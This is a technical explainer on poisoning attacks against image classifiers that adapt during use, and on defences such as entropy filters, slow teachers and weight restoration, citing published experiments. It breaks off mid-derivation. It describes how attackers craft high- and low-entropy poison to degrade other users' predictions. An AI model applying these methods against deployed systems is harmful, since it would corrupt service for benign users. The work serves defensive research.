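# Defences against poisoning in continual test-time adaptation: entropy filters, slow teachers and random weight restoration

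## Models that keep learning while in use

Test-time adaptation continues to change a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers normally fixed after training, while the model is in use. The model makes predictions on a batch of inputs, then adjusts its weights slightly using those same inputs, without being given the correct answers. Researchers developed the technique mostly to keep image classifiers accurate when the pictures change. It creates a security risk because anyone who can send inputs can also alter the model. An attacker can send *poisoned inputs*, which are designed so that the update harms the model's answers to other people.

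A vision model's accuracy falls, often by a lot, when its images start to look different, even though the objects and their names stay the same. Statisticians call this change covariate shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car's vision system that is trained mostly on clear daylight and may then meet snow, fog and glare on the road. A different camera can have a similar effect.

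One remedy is to train on more varied images from the start, but that covers only the conditions someone anticipated. Another is to collect the new images, label them and retrain, but labelling takes people and time, and the model has to keep making predictions meanwhile. Its operator may also lack the original training data. As Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues noted in *Tent* (2020), developers may release a model without its data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Test-time adaptation uses only the trained weights and the unlabelled inputs.

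*Continual* test-time adaptation is the version for long deployments. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) set it out as a separate problem. Conditions keep changing, with no signal to show when. The model sees each batch only once and must make its predictions immediately. Adaptation starts from the *source model*, which is the trained model before any adaptation, with weights $\theta_0$, and there are no scheduled resets to it.

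### One step of Tent

Tent, short for "test entropy", is the simplest method of this kind. It is based on entropy minimisation, which is still the dominant principle in the field, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026).

A step begins when a batch arrives, say 64 images. As the images pass through the network, each layer turns them into channels, grids of numbers that register patterns such as edges or textures. Batch normalisation layers put each channel on a common scale:

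$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\,\bar{x} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the scale and shift the network learned in training. An ordinary deployed network uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored from its training data. Tent discards these values and computes new ones, called *batch statistics*, from the current batch.

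Suppose a channel averaged 5 in training, with a standard deviation of 2, and fog reduces the images' contrast so that it now averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 2.5 is fairly high for a foggy image. Normalising with the stored statistics turns it into −1.25, so the later layers receive an unusually low value, while using the batch statistics turns it into +1. This correction also makes the answer for each image depend a little on the other images in its batch.

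The network finishes with a probability $p_c$ for each of $K$ classes. *Entropy* measures how uncertain that prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With three classes, the maximum is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. A prediction of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has an entropy of 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. A more confident prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39.

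Tent averages the entropy over the batch and then takes a gradient step, a small move of the adjustable weights in the direction that lowers it:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. The update changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the weights. Since the update comes after the predictions, it affects only the next batch.

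A little calculus gives the effect on a single prediction. Write $z_k$ for the raw score of class $k$, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The derivative of the entropy with respect to that score is $-p_k(\ln p_k + H)$, so a step that lowers entropy raises the score of any class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. For the prediction of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 that threshold is about 0.45. The first class goes up and the other two go down. A step of size 1 taken directly on the scores would produce 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, with an entropy of 0.65. (Tent reaches the scores indirectly, through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and in much smaller steps.)

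This calculation doesn't use the correct label, but Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues gave an empirical reason to expect it to improve the classifier. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy, so confidence could stand in, on average, for correctness. They also noted that the entropy for a single image can be reduced to zero simply by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Tent guards against this by using the same few scales and shifts for all the images in a batch, so a change has to sharpen many predictions at once.

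### The test sets

Most experiments in this field use three sets of deliberately damaged images. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C start from small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C from larger ones in 1,000 classes. Each applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity: several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as frost and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. In the usual continual test, the model receives the corruptions one after another at severity 5, the highest, and keeps its accumulated changes from one to the next. Each CIFAR set has 10,000 images per corruption, which makes a stream of 150,000 images.

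These streams are tidier than the data in real use. Maharana and colleagues point out that the corruptions and their order are fixed, the severity never drops, and no new classes of object appear. They advise against using the scores to predict general performance.

The streams are also short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer one, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run. Every image has two corruptions, and over the stream one fades while the other grows. CCC has three difficulty levels, at which a standard network that never adapts classifies about 34%, 17% and 2% of the images correctly.

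### What adaptation gains when nobody attacks

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, measured error, the share of images that a model misclassifies, on continual streams at severity 5. Their main subject was poisoning, but they began with streams that contained no attacker:

| Test set | Source model, error (%) | Tent, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 43.81 | 19.72 |
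| CIFAR100-C | 46.23 | 60.25 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.08 | 63.49 |

Adaptation cuts the error by more than half on CIFAR10-C, which is the reason to use it. The gain on ImageNet-C is smaller but still large. On CIFAR100-C, however, Tent leaves the model worse than if it had never adapted, even without an attacker. Five later methods in the same experiment reduced the error to between 29% and 32%, so the test set itself doesn't explain Tent's result.

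Much of the gain on CIFAR10-C comes from normalisation, and little from minimising entropy. Wang, Fink and colleagues separated the two on the same kind of stream. The source model misclassified 43.5% of images. Using batch statistics, with no gradient steps, reduced the error to 20.4%. Tent, which adds the gradient steps, finished at 20.7%. Its error fell to 18.6% only when it was told each time the corruption changed, so that it could reset to the source model, and that signal isn't available in real use. Something in the gradient steps therefore helped at first and did harm later.

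### How a model confirms its own mistakes

A *pseudo-label* is a model's own prediction used as if it were the correct label. Tent uses pseudo-labels implicitly, by minimising entropy. Ordinary training minimises $-\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$, where $q$ is the correct label and $p$ is the model's prediction. Replacing $q$ with $p$ gives the formula for entropy, so minimising entropy trains the model to match its own predictions.

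If the second class is the right one in the earlier prediction of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the same step raises the wrong class from 0.70 to 0.79 and lowers the right class from 0.20 to 0.14. The model will then probably give a similar image in the next batch a more confident wrong answer, which becomes the pseudo-label for another step in the same direction. Nothing in the loop can detect the mistake. This build-up of harm from learning on wrong pseudo-labels is called *error accumulation*.

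How much harm builds up seems to depend on how accurate the model is at the start. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tested Tent on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. A model trained on the house numbers misread 18.2% of the handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent lowered that to 10.0%. A model trained on the handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers, and Tent raised that to 79.8%.

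On a changing stream, adaptation can help at first and then do harm. Wang, Fink and colleagues recorded Tent's error on CIFAR100-C one corruption at a time. On the first, Gaussian noise, Tent's error was 37.2%, about half the source model's 73.0%. By the sixth, motion blur, Tent was much worse than the source model, at 48.3% against 30.8%. Even on the eleventh, an easy change of brightness, Tent's error was 70.4% against 29.5%. On the fifteenth and last, it was 90.4% against 41.2%. A run that used batch statistics but took no gradient steps also ended at 41.2%, so the gradient steps caused the damage.

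Press and colleagues say that a model has *collapsed* when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted source model. By that definition, Tent collapses on CIFAR100-C. Some papers use the word for a narrower symptom. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses "model collapse" to mean that a model assigns every input to one of a few classes. The two conditions often occur together, but a model can become less accurate than its source while still predicting a wide range of classes.

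Over CCC's 7.5 million images, Tent collapses almost completely. Press and colleagues reported that its accuracy averaged 3.9%, 1.4% and 0.51% over the three difficulty levels, compared with 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% for the source model. Using batch statistics alone gave higher accuracy than either, at 42.6%, 27.9% and 6.8%. Stream length also mattered for other methods, two of which stayed well ahead of the source model over 750,000 images but fell behind it on at least two of the three CCC levels.

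Stream length probably also explains an apparent disagreement about CIFAR10-C. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse there in 256 consecutive batches, and of its three methods Tent gave the largest average benefit. The paper limited its conclusion to that stream length and order of corruptions, and results do differ on longer streams. Maharana and colleagues report that Tent's error on CIFAR10-C can pass 50% after ten rounds of the corruptions, which is worse than not adapting. Wang, Fink and colleagues got a similar result on a gentler stream, in which each corruption slowly strengthened and then faded. Tent's error was 30.7%, against 24.8% for the source model. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still describes models whose accuracy drops to a few percent on long streams and does not recover.

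In 2022, researchers introduced three remedies for natural drift and for forgetting, the gradual loss of what the source model had learned. An *entropy filter* excludes inputs with entropy above a threshold from the weight update. A *slow teacher*, a copy of the model whose weights are a moving average of the adapting copy's, supplies the pseudo-labels. *Stochastic restoration* resets each weight to its value in $\theta_0$ with a small probability at every step. None of the three was designed to defend against an attacker, and the first studies of poisoned inputs appeared in 2023.

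## How poisoned inputs corrupt an adapting model

An adapting classifier's answers depend partly on what other people have sent. Write $B_t$ for the benign inputs that arrive at step $t$, $P_t$ for the attacker's inputs and $A$ for the adaptation method. The next weights depend on both groups:

$$\theta_{t+1} = A(\theta_t,\; B_t \cup P_t)$$

*Poisoning* an adapting model means choosing $P_t$ so that the model gives worse answers to benign inputs, which the attacker does not alter. Most studies measure the harm as *benign error*, the share of benign inputs that the model misclassifies. The *attack budget* is the attacker's share of the stream:

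$$r = \frac{|P|}{|P| + |B|}$$

The poisoned images in these studies are usually ordinary photographs with small changes. Researchers limit how far each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move. Some attackers have the narrower aim of making the model give particular victim inputs a label they choose. The *targeted success rate* measures how often they succeed.

### Three things that resemble poisoning

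An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that the model misclassifies it, and the harm is limited to that input. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this kind of attack evasion and list it separately from poisoning.

The two attacks also differ in practice. Su and colleagues filled half of a stream with standard adversarial examples and measured Tent's error on the benign half. The error fell from 19.72% to 18.55% on CIFAR10-C and from 60.25% to 42.36% on CIFAR100-C. A stronger evasion method, AutoAttack, raised the CIFAR10-C error only to 26.29%, while inputs designed as poison raised it to 73.86%. They argue that adversarial examples produce internal features unlike those of benign images, so what the model learns from them doesn't carry over. When they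 made confidently misclassified inputs match the features of benign images, Tent's error on CIFAR10-C rose from 20.22% to 54.07%. The error on CIFAR100-C probably fell because Tent's ordinary updates increase error on that test set, and inputs that the model classifies confidently produce small updates.

Attackers who poison the original training set have the same aim as those who poison an adapting model, but they plant bad data before training, and the finished model carries the fault into use. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why poisoning an adapting model is harder. Training passes over each planted example many times, whereas an adapting model usually learns from an input once. Most adaptation methods change only a small part of the weights. Benign inputs also keep arriving and pull the model back.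 But the attacker needs far less access. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) points out that submitting unlabelled inputs to a model already in use is enough.

Natural noise is the hardest of the three to tell apart from poisoning, because the only certain difference is intent. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) noted in *R.I.P* that ordinary users can degrade a model by accident if they send the same kind of inputs as an attacker would. But when Cong and colleagues adapted a model to one corruption and tested it on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, while poisoned inputs lowered it every time and by the most. They also found that benign corrupted images, like poisoned ones, gave the model a higher loss than clean images, so a high loss doesn't by itself identify an attacker.

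### Three routes of harm

One route is the gradient step. In Tent every input pulls on the same scales and shifts, but some inputs pull harder than others. Under the gradient formula for entropy, a ten-class prediction with 0.99 on the leading class pushes that class's score with a force of about 0.07. If the leading class has 0.40 and the other nine share the rest evenly, the force is about 0.43. Suppose a tenth of a batch consists of predictions of this uncertain kind and the rest are confident. The uncertain tenth then supplies about 40% of the total push. (There is a limit to this. For a perfectly even prediction the gradient is zero.)

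Poisoned inputs also corrupt the model through the pseudo-labels it produces at later steps. Once they have moved the weights, the model labels some benign inputs wrongly and trains on those mistakes. This is the same error accumulation, but started by the attacker, and it can continue after the attacker has stopped.

The remaining route is through batch statistics and needs no change to the weights. In the earlier example, the foggy channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalisation turned a value of 2.5 into +1. If a quarter of the batch consists of poisoned images whose value in that channel is 6, the batch mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation about 1.8, and the same benign value of 2.5 becomes −0.28. Later layers then receive a slightly low value instead of a high one. In Tent this effect lasts for only one batch, because the next batch gets its own statistics.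 The Distribution Invading Attack of Wu and colleagues works mostly through batch statistics.

Each of the three defences from 2022 acts on a different part of this process. An entropy filter acts on the gradient step by keeping uncertain inputs out of the loss. A slow teacher protects the pseudo-labels, because the weights that produce them change little from one batch to the next. Stochastic restoration removes changes already made to the weights, whichever input caused them. None of them protects the batch statistics. A filter can compute an input's entropy only after the network has made a prediction for it, and by then the input has already affected the statistics used in the normalisation layers.

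### What an attacker may know and do

Results in this field depend heavily on what a study allows its attacker to know and do. A white-box attacker sees the current weights, which change with every batch. In *MedBN* (2024), a study of robust batch statistics, this attacker also knows the adaptation method, any defence in place and the correct labels of the batch. A grey-box attacker has the source model, which is often a public download, but can't see the adapted weights. In Nguyen and Nguyen's *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), this attacker doesn't know the adaptation method either. A black-box attacker, such as the one in Hoang and colleagues' study, has no weights and can only send inputs and read the answers.

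Three other conditions matter as much. An attacker who can read other users' inputs can tailor the poison to them. One who acts before anyone else arrives meets a model that has not yet learned anything from benign inputs. The budget decides how much benign data is left to counteract the attack. The main early studies made quite different choices:

| Study | What the attacker knows | Other users' inputs | Timing | Attacker's share |
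|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights | Visible | In the victims' batch | 5% of a batch, for example |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method and similar training data, but no weights | Hidden | Before, after or among benign inputs | Anything up to 100% |
| Su and colleagues | Source weights, and the model's answers to the attacker's own inputs | Hidden | Among benign inputs | 10% to 50% |

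Hoang and colleagues call the attack by Cong and colleagues white-box, while Su and colleagues, and Nguyen and Nguyen, call it grey-box. Cong and colleagues say the attacker never has the target model's weights and doesn't know its architecture, so it has less access than either label implies.

### TePA, an untargeted attack

Cong and colleagues presented TePA, a "test-time poisoning attack", at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It aimed only to lower accuracy for all users. The attacker prepared the poisoned images on a stand-in model trained on different images, without querying the target, and changed each pixel value by at most 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. The targets were eight image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the test images were either clean or had severe glass blur, fog or loss of contrast.

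The attack targeted four adaptation methods. Test-time training (TTT) updates most of the network on a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA) takes no gradient steps and only keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics. The other two were Tent and robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), which resembles Tent but uses a loss less sensitive to wrong labels.

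All four methods lost accuracy, but at different rates. In the DUA result that Cong and colleagues cite in their abstract, ten poisoned images cut a CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on clean images from 76.20% to 41.83%. A TTT model that scored 61.90% on glass blur without adaptation fell to 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and 26.97% after 100. Tent lost much less. After 8,000 poisoned images, in 40 batches of 200, a CIFAR-10 model had lost 12.53 percentage points on fog and 15.20 on low contrast. RPL lost 7.73 and 10.07, but it had also gained less than Tent from benign inputs, because its conservative loss slowed learning from both benign and poisoned inputs.

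DUA's update rule goes a long way towards explaining the ten-image result. At each step it mixes the new input's statistics into the stored ones:

$$\hat\mu_t = (1-m_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t$$

In these experiments the mixing rate $m_t$ started at about 0.1 and declined towards 0.005. At those rates, the first ten inputs replace about 55% of the stored statistics, so an attacker who poisons the first inputs has far more influence than one who poisons later ones.

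The effects were smaller when the stream mixed poisoned and benign inputs. With a fifth of the inputs poisoned, Tent's accuracy fell by 2.90 points on clean images, 6.60 on glass blur, 4.90 on fog and 11.60 on low contrast. Earlier benign inputs gave only limited protection. On glass blur, 5,000 benign inputs raised TTT's accuracy by 8.50 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.60.

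The damage faded once the poisoning stopped and benign inputs continued. DUA models given 50 or 500 poisoned images both returned to about 66% accuracy on glass blur after 500 benign images, well above the source model's 58.10%. When the 500 benign images came before 500 poisoned ones, accuracy ended at 44.43%. These results again fit the update rule, since at a mixing rate of 0.005, a poisoned contribution shrinks to $0.995^{500}$, about 8% of its original size, over 500 benign inputs. Cong and colleagues reported similar trends for the other three methods.

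But that recovery happened under favourable conditions, with short streams and benign images that had the same corruption as the test images. Tent can deteriorate on a long, changing stream even without an attacker, so benign inputs won't necessarily repair it. Hoang and colleagues think a model that has stopped predicting some classes can't recover unless its operator resets the weights to $\theta_0$.

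Cong and colleagues also tried four defences on a TTT model facing fog. None changed how the model updates itself. Three altered the inputs before the model received them, by storing colours with fewer bits, resizing and padding images at random, or compressing them as JPEGs. With these three, accuracy still fell as poisoned images accumulated. The fourth, adversarial training, adds attack images to the original training data. This stopped the fall, but the model started out less accurate and each pass over the training data took about 13 times as long. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes all four defences as ineffective.

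### A stricter test

Su and colleagues argued that these early studies overstated the risk by assuming too powerful an attacker. A company that runs an adapting model on its own servers doesn't show outsiders its current weights or show one customer another's inputs. An attacker also can't count on submitting inputs before other users do. They also objected to attacks that send the model many trial inputs, since repeated queries could raise an alarm and each one changes the model. Their protocol therefore allows only a grey-box attacker, who never sees benign inputs and acts during adaptation. Every input the attacker sends counts against the attack budget.

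They also objected that in the Distribution Invading Attack, poison shares a batch with its victims, so it can work by distorting that batch's statistics without changing the model's weights. In their own streams, poisoned batches come between benign ones, so the results mainly measure the harm caused by changes to the weights.

Under these rules the earlier attacks were much weaker. Across seven adaptation methods on CIFAR10-C, benign error averaged 18.28% with no attack, 20.05% with an adapted version of the Distribution Invading Attack and 21.73% with an adapted TePA. Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. Their criticism of TePA is only partly fair, because Cong and colleagues did test mixed streams. However, the losses in those tests were smaller, which supports the general point.

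Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks that obey the same rules. *High-entropy poison* is meant to make the model spread its probability over every class except the correct one. Such uncertain inputs tend to cause large updates, and excluding the correct class keeps those updates from reinforcing the right answer. *Low-entropy poison* is designed to get past an entropy filter, an obvious countermeasure to the first attack, by making the model confident in a wrong class. It also spreads the wrong answers over many classes, because some adaptation methods give less weight to inputs from a class that the model already predicts too often.

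With half the stream poisoned, the seven methods averaged 36.25% error under the high-entropy attack and 35.61% under the low-entropy one, about twice their error without an attack. The claim that earlier work overstated the risk therefore holds for the earlier attacks, but it doesn't show that adaptation is safe.

Keeping the current weights secret offered little protection. The attacker kept a copy of the source model up to date using the probabilities that the adapting model returned for the attacker's own inputs. Against Tent on CIFAR10-C, the high-entropy attack reached 73.86% error with this copy and 73.62% with the real weights. The low-entropy attack reached 54.07% with the copy and 56.75% with the real weights. With the source model alone, the high-entropy attack reached at most 63.00% and the low-entropy attack at most 38.09%.

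### How much of the stream the attacker needs

The protocol restricts what the attacker knows but allows it a lot in other ways. In the standard setting, the attacker supplies half of all inputs, a share that few outsiders could reach on a busy service. It can change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is more than twice TePA's limit and nearly ten times the 8/255 that Wu and colleagues give as an example for attacks meant to escape a human inspector. Su and colleagues respond that the severe corruption in the test images makes the changes harder to notice. The attacker also knows the correct labels of the images it starts from, an assumption that *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* criticises as impractical.

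For Tent on CIFAR10-C, Su and colleagues repeated both attacks with smaller budgets. The source model's error on this test set was 43.81%.

| Attack budget | No attack, benign error (%) | Low-entropy poison (%) | High-entropy poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.72 | 22.44 | 39.20 |
| 20% | 20.39 | 27.60 | 62.19 |
| 50% | 19.72 | 54.07 | 73.86 |

When high-entropy poison makes up 10% of the stream, it nearly doubles Tent's error, which cancels most of the benefit of adapting. At 20%, the model is clearly worse than if it had never adapted. Low-entropy poison needs a much larger share to do this. It adds less than two points at 10%, and of the three shares tested, only 50% raises the error above the source model's. These figures all use the 0.3 limit, so they don't show what a small share of poison would achieve with less visible changes.

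The timing of the poisoned batches made little difference in this protocol. Concentrating them in a short period instead of spacing them evenly raised the high-entropy result at a 50% budget from 73.86% to 74.93%.

### Poison that spreads between devices

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each device, or client, updates its own copy, and a server averages the updates and sends the result back. If the clients adapt while in use, poison sent to one of them can reach the others through the average. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten clients, five of them malicious. The attacker poisoned half of each malicious client's inputs, or a quarter of all inputs, and saw the shared model but no other client's data or updates.

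With plain averaging on CIFAR100-C, the benign clients' accuracy under Tent fell from 68.13% to 55.15%. On CIFAR10-C it fell only from 81.19% to 77.95%. The losses were larger for CoTTA, the method in which Wang, Fink and colleagues combined a slow teacher with stochastic restoration. Its accuracy fell from 65.94% to 50.67% on CIFAR100-C and from 81.61% to 74.82% on CIFAR10-C. Iftee and colleagues attribute the larger losses to CoTTA updating more weights.

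Poison probably doesn't account for all of CoTTA's drop in accuracy. In a control run, the clients shared nothing, so no poison could reach the benign ones. Their accuracy under CoTTA was still 4.51 points lower on CIFAR100-C, and 3.33 points lower on CIFAR10-C, than in the run with no malicious clients. Under Tent, the gaps were 1.41 and 0.11 points. Differences between the clients' data may explain part of these gaps, since the attack runs average over five benign clients and the clean runs over all ten.

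## Discarding uncertain inputs

An entropy filter decides with one comparison whether the model learns from an input. The model makes its predictions as usual and computes the entropy $H(x)$ of each one. The weight update then uses only the inputs whose entropy is below a threshold $E_0$:

$$L = \sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \mathbb{1}[H(x) < E_0]\; H(x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model still answers an input that fails the test, and that input still affects the batch statistics. The filter adds almost no computation because the model has to make the prediction anyway.

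### EATA's rule

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, and later studies of filtering usually take it as their reference point. They designed it to save computing time by skipping gradient calculations, and to stop the model forgetting how to classify undamaged images. In a preliminary experiment, they sorted noisy ImageNet-C images by entropy and let Tent adapt to only part of the set. The low-entropy images helped most, and adding the highest-entropy images made the model less accurate.

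EATA sets the threshold at $E_0 = 0.4 \ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. A prediction split evenly over $n$ classes has an entropy of $\ln n$, so the threshold equals the entropy of an even split over $K^{0.4}$ classes, which is 2.5 classes on CIFAR10-C, 6.3 on CIFAR100-C and 15.8 on ImageNet-C. EATA therefore discards an input whose prediction is split evenly over three classes on CIFAR10-C, but keeps one split evenly over six on CIFAR100-C.

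Inputs that pass don't all count equally. Each gets a weight that rises as its entropy falls:

$$w(x) = e^{\,E_0 - H(x)}$$

The weight is 1 at the threshold and reaches $K^{0.4}$, or about 2.5 with ten classes, for a prediction with no uncertainty.

A further test drops redundant inputs. EATA keeps a moving average $m$ of the predictions it has learned from, replacing a tenth of it at each step. It then compares each new prediction $p(x)$ with that average, and uses the input only if the two point in sufficiently different directions:

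$$\cos\big(p(x),\, m\big) < \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Niu and colleagues added this test to save computation, since similar predictions produce similar gradients, but it also limits how far one class can dominate. If the average is equal across all ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and passes. Once one class makes up about 13% of the average, with the other nine sharing the rest evenly, confident predictions of that class exceed 0.4 and are discarded. Poison that always pushed towards the same wrong class would soon exceed this limit, which is why the low-entropy attack of Su and colleagues spreads its wrong answers over many classes.

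The last part of EATA is a penalty against forgetting, which is separate from the filter:

$$\beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

The sum covers the adjustable weights, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The importance $\omega_i$ measures how sensitive the source model is to weight $i$. Before adaptation begins, EATA estimates it on a small set of ordinary unlabelled images by treating the source model's predictions as labels and averaging the squared gradient of the loss. The penalty then restrains important weights more strongly from moving away from their source values. Because it applies whatever caused the movement, it is the only part of EATA that resists damage from poison that has already passed the filter.

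These parts work well when there is no attacker. On ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, Tent learned from all 50,000 images and finished with an error of 71.6%. Adding the threshold and the weight cut the error to 65.7% while using only 26,694 images. Adding the redundancy test cut the error to 65.0% and the number of images to 19,121. When Niu and colleagues ran the corruptions one after another without resets, Tent's accuracy fell to zero after the first three, on both corrupted and clean images. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its starting level.

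### A flatter minimum, or a stricter entry test

Many of the same researchers later developed SAR ("sharpness-aware and reliable" entropy minimisation). In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) recorded the size of Tent's gradients while a model collapsed. The gradients suddenly grew and then shrank to almost nothing, by which time the model was giving every image the same class. This suggested excluding inputs with large gradients, but gradient sizes vary so much between models and types of corruption that no single cut-off would suit them all. Entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln K$, so SAR uses EATA's entropy threshold as a stand-in for gradient size. It drops EATA's weighting, redundancy test and penalty.

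Some inputs with large gradients still pass, and SAR tries to make the model less sensitive to them. It looks for a *flat minimum*, a region where small changes to the weights hardly alter the entropy:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} \; H(x;\, \theta + \epsilon)$$

Each SAR update takes two gradient calculations. SAR uses the first to move the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It then computes the second gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. SAR also resets the adjustable weights to their source values if the running average of entropy becomes very low, which is a symptom of collapse.

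Niu and colleagues tested the parts on a hard stream without an attacker, made up of ImageNet-C images sorted by class. A vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't use batch statistics, averaged 47.6% accuracy with plain entropy minimisation. The filter raised this to 53.1%, the search for flat minima to 54.5% and the reset to 58.2%. Nearly all of the reset's benefit came from two corruptions, snow and frost. On a second network, the filter and the search for flat minima produced the whole gain, from 24.6% to 37.0%.

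Whereas EATA and SAR exclude the inputs that look worst, *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) admits only those that look best. It learns only from a memory of 64 inputs. An input can enter the memory only if the model gives its most likely class a probability above a threshold, which is 0.99 on CIFAR10-C. To keep the memory balanced across predicted classes, a new input normally replaces a random one from the most common class. SoTTA then adapts to the memory using the same search for flat minima as SAR.

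Gong and colleagues tested SoTTA, EATA and SAR on CIFAR10-C images mixed with an equal number of images made of random pixels. The source model classified 57.7% of the real images correctly. Adding the noise reduced SoTTA's accuracy on the real images only from 82.2% to 80.0%, but reduced EATA's from 82.4% to 36.0% and SAR's from 78.3% to 58.3%. In a preliminary study, SoTTA excluded 99.98% of the noisy inputs, compared with 33.55% for EATA and SAR.

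As evidence about security, these 2023 figures are mainly of historical interest. Nobody had designed the random images to look convincing, so a confidence threshold could filter them out easily. Su and colleagues designed their low-entropy poison to produce confident predictions, but they did not test SoTTA.

The confidence threshold also seems to contribute less to accuracy than the exclusion rates suggest. With the random images in the stream, the search for flat minima alone reached 60.5% accuracy. Adding the confidence threshold raised this to 68.7%, while adding class balance instead raised it to 77.7%. Gong and colleagues noticed that the model tends to put random images into a few classes, so balancing the memory limits how many random images it can hold. An attacker who spreads poison over many classes would remove that advantage.

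### Three poisoned inputs and two thresholds

Su and colleagues tested an entropy filter as a separate defence, with a threshold of $0.05 \ln K$, much stricter than EATA's. With ten classes, their threshold is 0.115 and EATA's is 0.921. The table shows how both thresholds treat three possible predictions for a poisoned input, with any remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes.

| Prediction | Entropy | Threshold 0.921 | Threshold 0.115 | EATA's weight |
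|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the nine wrong classes | 2.20 | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| 90% on one wrong class | 0.54 | Passes | Fails | 1.5 |
| 99% on one wrong class | 0.08 | Passes | Passes | 2.3 |

The filter stops the uncertain input at either threshold, but stops the one at 90% only at the tighter threshold. The most confident mistake passes both, and EATA gives it about 2.3 times the weight of an input that only just qualifies. A slightly more confident mistake would also pass SoTTA's confidence threshold of 0.99. Swapping the probabilities of the right class and a wrong one leaves entropy unchanged, so no entropy threshold can separate a confident right answer from an equally confident wrong one.

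Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, modified EATA to curb the overconfidence that entropy minimisation produces. Their version, EATA-C, trains the full network and randomly chosen parts of it to make similar predictions, and lowers the model's confidence on inputs to which they assign different labels. This might also help against some poisoned inputs that the model classifies confidently, but only if the full network and its parts disagree about them.

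### Do uncertain inputs cause large updates?

The size of an update doesn't simply increase with the input's entropy. Filtering is usually justified on the grounds that uncertain inputs move the weights more, and the earlier calculation for a mixed batch seems to support this.

The earlier formula for the gradient with respect to a raw score $z_k$, often called a logit, shows why. It follows from the fact that raising one score raises that class's probability and lowers all the others:

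$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c\,(\delta_{ck} - p_k)$$

Here $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_c (\ln p_c + 1)\,p_c\,(\delta_{ck} - p_k) = -p_k(\ln p_k + H)$$

The gradient is zero when the prediction is uniform, because every $\ln p_k$ equals $-\ln K$ and cancels with $H$, which equals $\ln K$. It is also zero at full confidence, because the leading class has $\ln p_k = 0$ and $H = 0$, and the other classes have zero probability. The gradient must therefore be largest somewhere between these extremes.

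With two classes at probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the size of the push on either score simplifies to

$$g(p) = p(1-p)\left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

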